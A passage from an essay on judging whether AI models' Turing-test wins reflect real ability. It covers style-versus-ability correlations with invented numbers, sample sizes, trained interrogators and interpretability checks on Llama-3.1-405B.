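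Suppose, using invented numbers, that winning has a correlation of 0.5 with ability and 0.8 with style, and that style and ability have a correlation of 0.5. The win rate then looks like a moderately good measure of ability, but the formula gives only about 0.19, so most of the apparent connection comes from style. A defender of the test could reply that choosing a suitable style takes intelligence, in which case both the formula and the rewriting experiment remove some of what we wanted to measure.

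Such a study would need many models. With 20 models, a correlation of 0.5 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.07 to 0.77. Several versions of one company's model would provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated models, because they probably share strengths and faults.

The lack of skilled interrogators is easier to fix. Marcus says in *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test* that fooling many ordinary people doesn't mean a machine could fool a trained judge. An experimenter could train one group of interrogators on old transcripts, then have them and an untrained group question the same machines and human witnesses. If the trained group identified the machines more often without mistaking more humans for machines, the machines' earlier success would have depended on the judges' inexperience. The trained group would need fresh questions, because published transcripts and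 advice on catching machines can end up in a later model's training data.

Finally, researchers can examine the internal states of at least one of the machines that passed, since Meta has released the parameters of Llama-3.1-405B. An interrogator could mention early in the game that she is left-handed, then ask much later which of two pairs of scissors would suit her. As with the story about the key, researchers could change the state that seems to record that she is left-handed and see whether the answer changes. Unlike the win rate, this would show whether the model was keeping track of what she had told it.
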